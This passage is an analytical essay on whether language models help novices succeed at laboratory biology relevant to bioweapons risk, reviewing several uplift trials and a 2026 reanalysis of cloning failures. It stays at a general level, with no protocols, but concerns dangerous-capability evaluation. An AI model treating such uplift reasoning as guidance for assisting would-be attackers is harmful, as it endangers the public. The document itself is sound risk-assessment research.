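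A simple model helps to sort out these claims. Suppose that a project succeeds only if a person is oriented, gets correct advice, carries it out properly and has the materials. Then

chance of success = orientation × correct advice × execution × materials

where each factor is the chance of clearing that hurdle, given that he has cleared the ones before it. Take the man who wants to clean and scan his father's films at home. All the numbers are invented.

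| Situation | Orientation | Correct advice | Execution | Materials | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| The same, with orientation doubled | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 0.4% |
| The same, perfectly oriented | 100% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Perfectly oriented, but the films have already crumbled | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| A skilled hobbyist with a good scanner | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 7.2% |
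| The hobbyist, with orientation doubled | 40% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 14.4% |

Doubling the beginner's orientation doubles his chance of success, but the chance is still tiny. Once the films have crumbled, orientation does not help at all. Bleek's account implies roughly the same about the cult, whose organism was unsuitable. The hobbyist gains most in absolute terms because he can do everything else, which makes him more like Endo than like a beginner.

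The product also makes premise 5 more exact. Raising a factor to 100% multiplies the chance of success by five if the factor started at 20%, and by ten if it started at 10%. So orientation is a main barrier for someone if it is among their smallest factors. For a complete beginner, it might be far below 20%. If a model raised it from 1% to 50%, the beginner's chance of success would rise fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%.

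Doubling even a small chance of success matters if the harm would be enormous, because it doubles the expected harm. A model would also probably change more than one factor. If it doubled the factors for orientation, correct advice and execution, the beginner's chance of success would rise eightfold, to 1.6%. But a model could also lower a factor. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models from 2025 often gave novices incorrect advice in a laboratory trial, so tacit knowledge was not their only obstacle.

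The formula leaves out how many people try. Sandbrink worried that AI assistants could make a laboratory feat look more achievable and so tempt more groups to attempt it, even if each group's chances stayed poor. Something like this has happened without AI. Philip Egert, another of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader said his organization became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying that such weapons were easy to make. After years of failure, Asahara suspected that the Americans had been saying so deliberately to make groups like his waste their time.

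## Laboratory trials with novices

Historical cases can't show how much a language model would have helped, because nobody in them had one. Experimenters can test this more directly by giving beginners a harmless laboratory project, letting only some of them use models, and checking what they produce. Participants have to find an approach, get sound advice and carry it out by hand, so such a trial covers several factors in the product at once.

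### Two small pilots

Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Some participants could use a version of Claude, and the others had only the internet. The company saw no evidence that Claude helped, but both groups did surprisingly well. That left Claude little room to raise the success rate, so the trial is poor evidence about uplift. Anthropic took the results as a sign that tacit knowledge may hold beginners back less than many people think. A trial this small and easy can't establish that, and the company later co-sponsored a larger one.

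In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. Each had to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, a three-day project. The researchers supplied all the materials. Five participants could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early "reasoning" model, and the other five could use only the internet.

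On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, bringing the totals to four with the model and two without it, although the paper gives the total without it as three.

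When participants in the Los Alamos pilot got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include writing another prompt with them. The experts tried not to give away the next step, but they still helped novices work out what to ask, which was the critics' complaint about the 2023 study of a model without safeguards. The pilot therefore can't show that a novice alone would have got as much from o1. The experts also helped the control group, which may be why the researchers found the task too easy to separate the two groups well.

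An earlier version of the pilot used a ChatGPT model that could handle audio and video. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Even a novice can catch that mistake, so the paradox of undetectable bad advice doesn't apply to every model error. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but participants said its replies were so detailed that reading them slowed the work.

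### Goals without instructions

The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers.

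Participants had five tasks: to measure small volumes accurately with a pipette, keep human cells alive over several generations, join pieces of DNA into a larger piece (cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three tasks formed a "core sequence", which stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Participants got an objective for each task, but no protocol. One objective was to grow cells for three generations with more than 85% of them alive. Staff taught participants safety rules but didn't explain the equipment. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

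Participants in this trial had to find out which steps a task involved and which items on the shelf mattered. That makes the trial much more relevant to orientation than most desk trials, in which participants answered questions that an expert had written.

However, the researchers had already done some of the orienting by dividing the project into five tasks. A novice starting from a plain-language goal would have to discover that cell culture was one of them. The objectives also contained technical terms, such as "passage" (a transfer of growing cells to fresh containers), which participants could type into a search engine even though nobody had defined them. The trial could therefore test whether models help people find their way within a task, but it provided little evidence about whether they help people identify the tasks.

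About half of the participants were studying biological sciences, so many presumably knew some of the vocabulary despite having little laboratory experience. They would have fewer terms to learn from a model than a philosophy graduate would.

Both groups could read forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Only the model group could therefore ask questions and get replies, so the measured benefit of using a model may be larger than it would be over ordinary internet use. This matters less for would-be attackers, who couldn't safely post their questions anyway.

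### Who finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a *P* value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. But the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, and didn't correct for testing several tasks. People who attend nearly every session may also differ from those who drop out. The cell culture result is therefore some evidence that models help, but not conclusive.

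The result for the core sequence depended on very few people. One fewer person finished with models than without, and one more would have made the two rates almost identical. In both groups, several times as many people finished as the product of the three task success rates would predict (about 2.0% with models and 1.2% without). That calculation assumes success in each task is independent of success in the others, but the same people tended to succeed at everything, which partly explains the difference.

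Models could have helped considerably without the trial detecting it. The researchers estimated that if models had doubled the odds of finishing the core sequence, raising the completion rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The researchers had expected many more people to finish, and they recruited enough participants to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%.

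The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed as those without, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a slight harm or a substantial benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' desk trial, which used models from about the same period, novices with models had more than four times the odds of a correct answer.

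In a separate forecasting study, specialists and people with good forecasting records expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core sequence. Both forecasts were too high, but the one for the model group was much further off. According to a post for METR by one of the trial's co-authors, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable for the models of mid-2025.

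### Getting started

The model group did better on partial progress. The researchers divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, starting with whether a person began the task at all. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of them. The exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead at 16.)

Counting the steps at which people with models led greatly overstates the evidence that models help, because the steps aren't independent. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so an early lead tends to carry over into later steps, and the same people worked on all four tasks. If each step were an independent coin toss, a lead at 21 or more of the 22 steps would happen by chance about once in 180,000 trials. When the researchers analyzed each task's steps together, they put the probability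 that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, which is moderate evidence of a benefit.

Orientation should help most near the beginning, when a person has to choose an approach and work out what it requires. The cell culture results fit this pattern. Of the participants with models, 75.3% got their cells through the first generation, compared with 64.5% of those without. Among the people who got that far, 91% with models and 86% without finished the task, so most of the gap had opened by the first generation. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

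The early lead doesn't prove that the models told participants something they wouldn't have asked about. Participants could usually get good step-by-step instructions for cell culture by asking, and clear instructions would also produce an early lead. Telling the two explanations apart would require the chat logs.

In the cloning task, the model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no quicker to request the right ones. A model can evidently make a beginner confident enough to choose an approach without helping them choose the right one. This resembles the false assurance that Melumad and Yun found in people who read summaries. The novices who chose a plan later may have spent the extra time reading.

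### Videos and follow-up questions

Both groups most often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The researchers suggest that demonstrations work better than text for teaching some laboratory skills, such as keeping a sample uncontaminated or judging by eye whether cells look healthy. That seems right, and a video can also show viewers something they didn't know to ask about. Someone who watches an archivist unroll a brittle film will notice how slowly she does it, even if they had never wondered about speed.

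However, this comparison may slightly understate how helpful participants found the models. Participants divided their time between several models, so those who found them helpful could have split their votes among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while those who favored YouTube had only one option to vote for.

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day, but how much they used the models didn't predict success at cell culture. About 40% never uploaded a photograph, although everyone had received four hours of training in using models. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude. A beginner who couldn't tell whether his cells were healthy, and didn't know the words for what he saw, could have sent a picture, but many apparently didn't think of it or didn't expect it to work.

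During the trial, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work hadn't simply been harder for one group.

The researchers' explanation resembles the regress about asking questions. They note that experts write most biology benchmarks, using technical terms, whereas a novice may not recognize an incomplete answer or "know what follow-up questions to ask". This is their interpretation of the results, since the trial didn't measure how often participants failed because of a question they hadn't asked. A later study of the cloning task suggests that the models' answers were often the bigger problem.

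### Where the cloning plans went wrong

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a new analysis of the model group's chats and laboratory notebooks. To succeed at cloning, a participant first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them. Both choices can be made on a computer before any lab work begins.

In the original records, the models appeared to have handled this part well. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the researchers had classed 56 as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct products, so it looked as if 44 people had a good plan but failed at the lab work. This would have been strong evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

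But the researchers had counted a request as correct if it included the right pieces, whatever else was on the list. If the man with the films needs one size of splicing tape and orders every size in the catalog, he has ordered the right tape but may still use the wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked which pieces each participant used in the last attempt before giving up or running out of time. They found that 27 of the 60 had used a combination that couldn't have worked, and four others had the right pieces but the wrong method.

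| Stage of the cloning task | People | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Made the correct products | 12 | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were working from a plan that could not have succeeded, and the other 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. Better advice could therefore have prevented many failures that had looked like a lack of skill.

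However, the mistakes weren't mainly failures of orientation. The task told participants to make particular products from a set of pieces, so they knew they had to find out which pieces to use. Many asked, and the models often gave wrong answers, which belong under correct advice in the product. A beginner would have been less likely to know that there were several methods of joining DNA, and would have had a greater need for a model to mention this. Of those with the right pieces, 88% also had the right method. That is a good sign for orientation, though they could have learned about the method from a website.

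Participants could also get sequencing results for their DNA within a day, so they could quickly find out that something was wrong. But they couldn't tell from a failed result whether the mistake was in the plan or the pipetting. Some may have repeated the procedure more carefully with the same wrong pieces.

### Whether a right plan would have been enough

Rodriguez and colleagues say that as many as 41% of novices could succeed at cloning if a model gave them all a correct plan. The rate could be lower, because the 29 people with a workable plan weren't a random sample. They may have written clearer prompts, checked the answers more carefully or been more willing to start again, and such people would probably also do better at the bench. Nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right pieces.

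If those 31 had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. If they had succeeded half as often, the total would have been about 18, or 24% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. Correct plans might have put the model group ahead of the internet group instead of slightly behind it. But the 41% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 29 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

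The figure could also be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues classified people by their last attempt, so some of the 29 may have found the right plan only near the end of the eight weeks. If they had had the plan on the first day, they would have had more time to practice.

A more serious gap is that the published stages cover only the model group. At least 14 people in the internet group must have found a workable plan, because that many completed the task, but others may have had one too. The models' bad advice explains much of why their users failed, but we can't tell from it whether those users planned worse than people who searched for themselves. The bad advice also casts doubt on the finding that the two groups were equally slow to request the right materials, because that finding used the same generous definition.

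### Newer models and poor prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared advice from mid-2025 models with advice from 2026 models. They found that the older models made several serious mistakes that the newer ones did not, and that low-quality prompts worsened the older models' advice much more.

The second finding matters more for the orientation argument. A model that gives good advice only when the prompt is well written mostly helps people who already know what to include. If it gives the same advice to someone who writes a clumsy prompt, it reduces the expert's advantage.

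This comparison looked only at advice, and nobody has tested the newer advice with beginners in a laboratory. In the home movies calculation, raising the chance of correct advice from 50% to 100% can at most double the chance of success if the person's manual skill stays the same. But Rodriguez and colleagues are probably right that a trial with newer models would find more uplift, at least in tasks where wrong advice was what stopped people, so the mid-2025 result shouldn't reassure us much about the models of December 2026.

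Testing models through a chat window may also understate what they can do. Chan and colleagues point out that a model can become more capable when software lets it plan and use other programs. Such software would help with choosing pieces of DNA, since a program can check whether the pieces fit together. The trial's researchers also warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

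### What the trial tests

The internet group provides some of the best evidence on premises 1 and 2, that searchers must already know which terms to use and that novices don't know them. Given only an objective, more than half of this group grew three generations of living cells without a protocol, a teacher or a model. Beginners can evidently orient themselves by searching when a task has a name and people have written a lot about it. Laboratories everywhere teach cell culture to newcomers, and the web has plenty of guides and videos on it. The result doesn't carry over to a project that nobody has named for the novice or explained to outsiders.

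The trial only partly tested premise 3, that a model can supply the terms and questions from a plain-language goal, because the researchers had already divided up the project and named its parts. Its results most challenge premise 4, that the novice can use what the model supplies. Participants had to use the replies to produce living cells and working DNA, and they mostly failed, though people without models failed about as often. The reanalysis shows that much of what the models supplied for cloning was wrong, so not all the failures there can be attributed to the novices.

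The trial offers only indirect evidence for premise 5, that missing orientation is one of the main things stopping would-be attackers. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory to order from, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project. The researchers also made the cloning simpler than it would be in practice. A novice attacker would face all the obstacles that the trial removed or reduced, and a model might help him more with some than with others.

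In the dispute about manual skill, the trial supports Jia and colleagues on how quickly beginners can pick up basic techniques. Half the internet group met the standard for accurate pipetting within about three days of starting, and half the model group within about two, whereas the Manchester amateurs had needed weeks. The researchers also thought the high success rate in cell culture challenged the assumption that people have to learn it from a mentor. But at least three-quarters of each group failed at each of the later tasks, so learning to pipette did not make most of them able to do the whole job.

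A repeat of the trial would be much more informative with a third group that had a correct written plan and no model. If this group did far better than the internet group, finding the plan would have been a major obstacle. If it did about as badly, the major obstacle would have been the bench work. The comparison would also replace the guesswork about the 31 people with bad plans. Measuring the effect of orientation separately would still require a group with only a reading list, as in the four-group design for desk trials.

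No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published yet. METR's post recommends repeating such trials every six months or so, since four new models came out while this one was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, and the post says finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The participants left the laboratory more than 15 months ago, but their results are still the best available measure of what a novice can do in a laboratory with a model.
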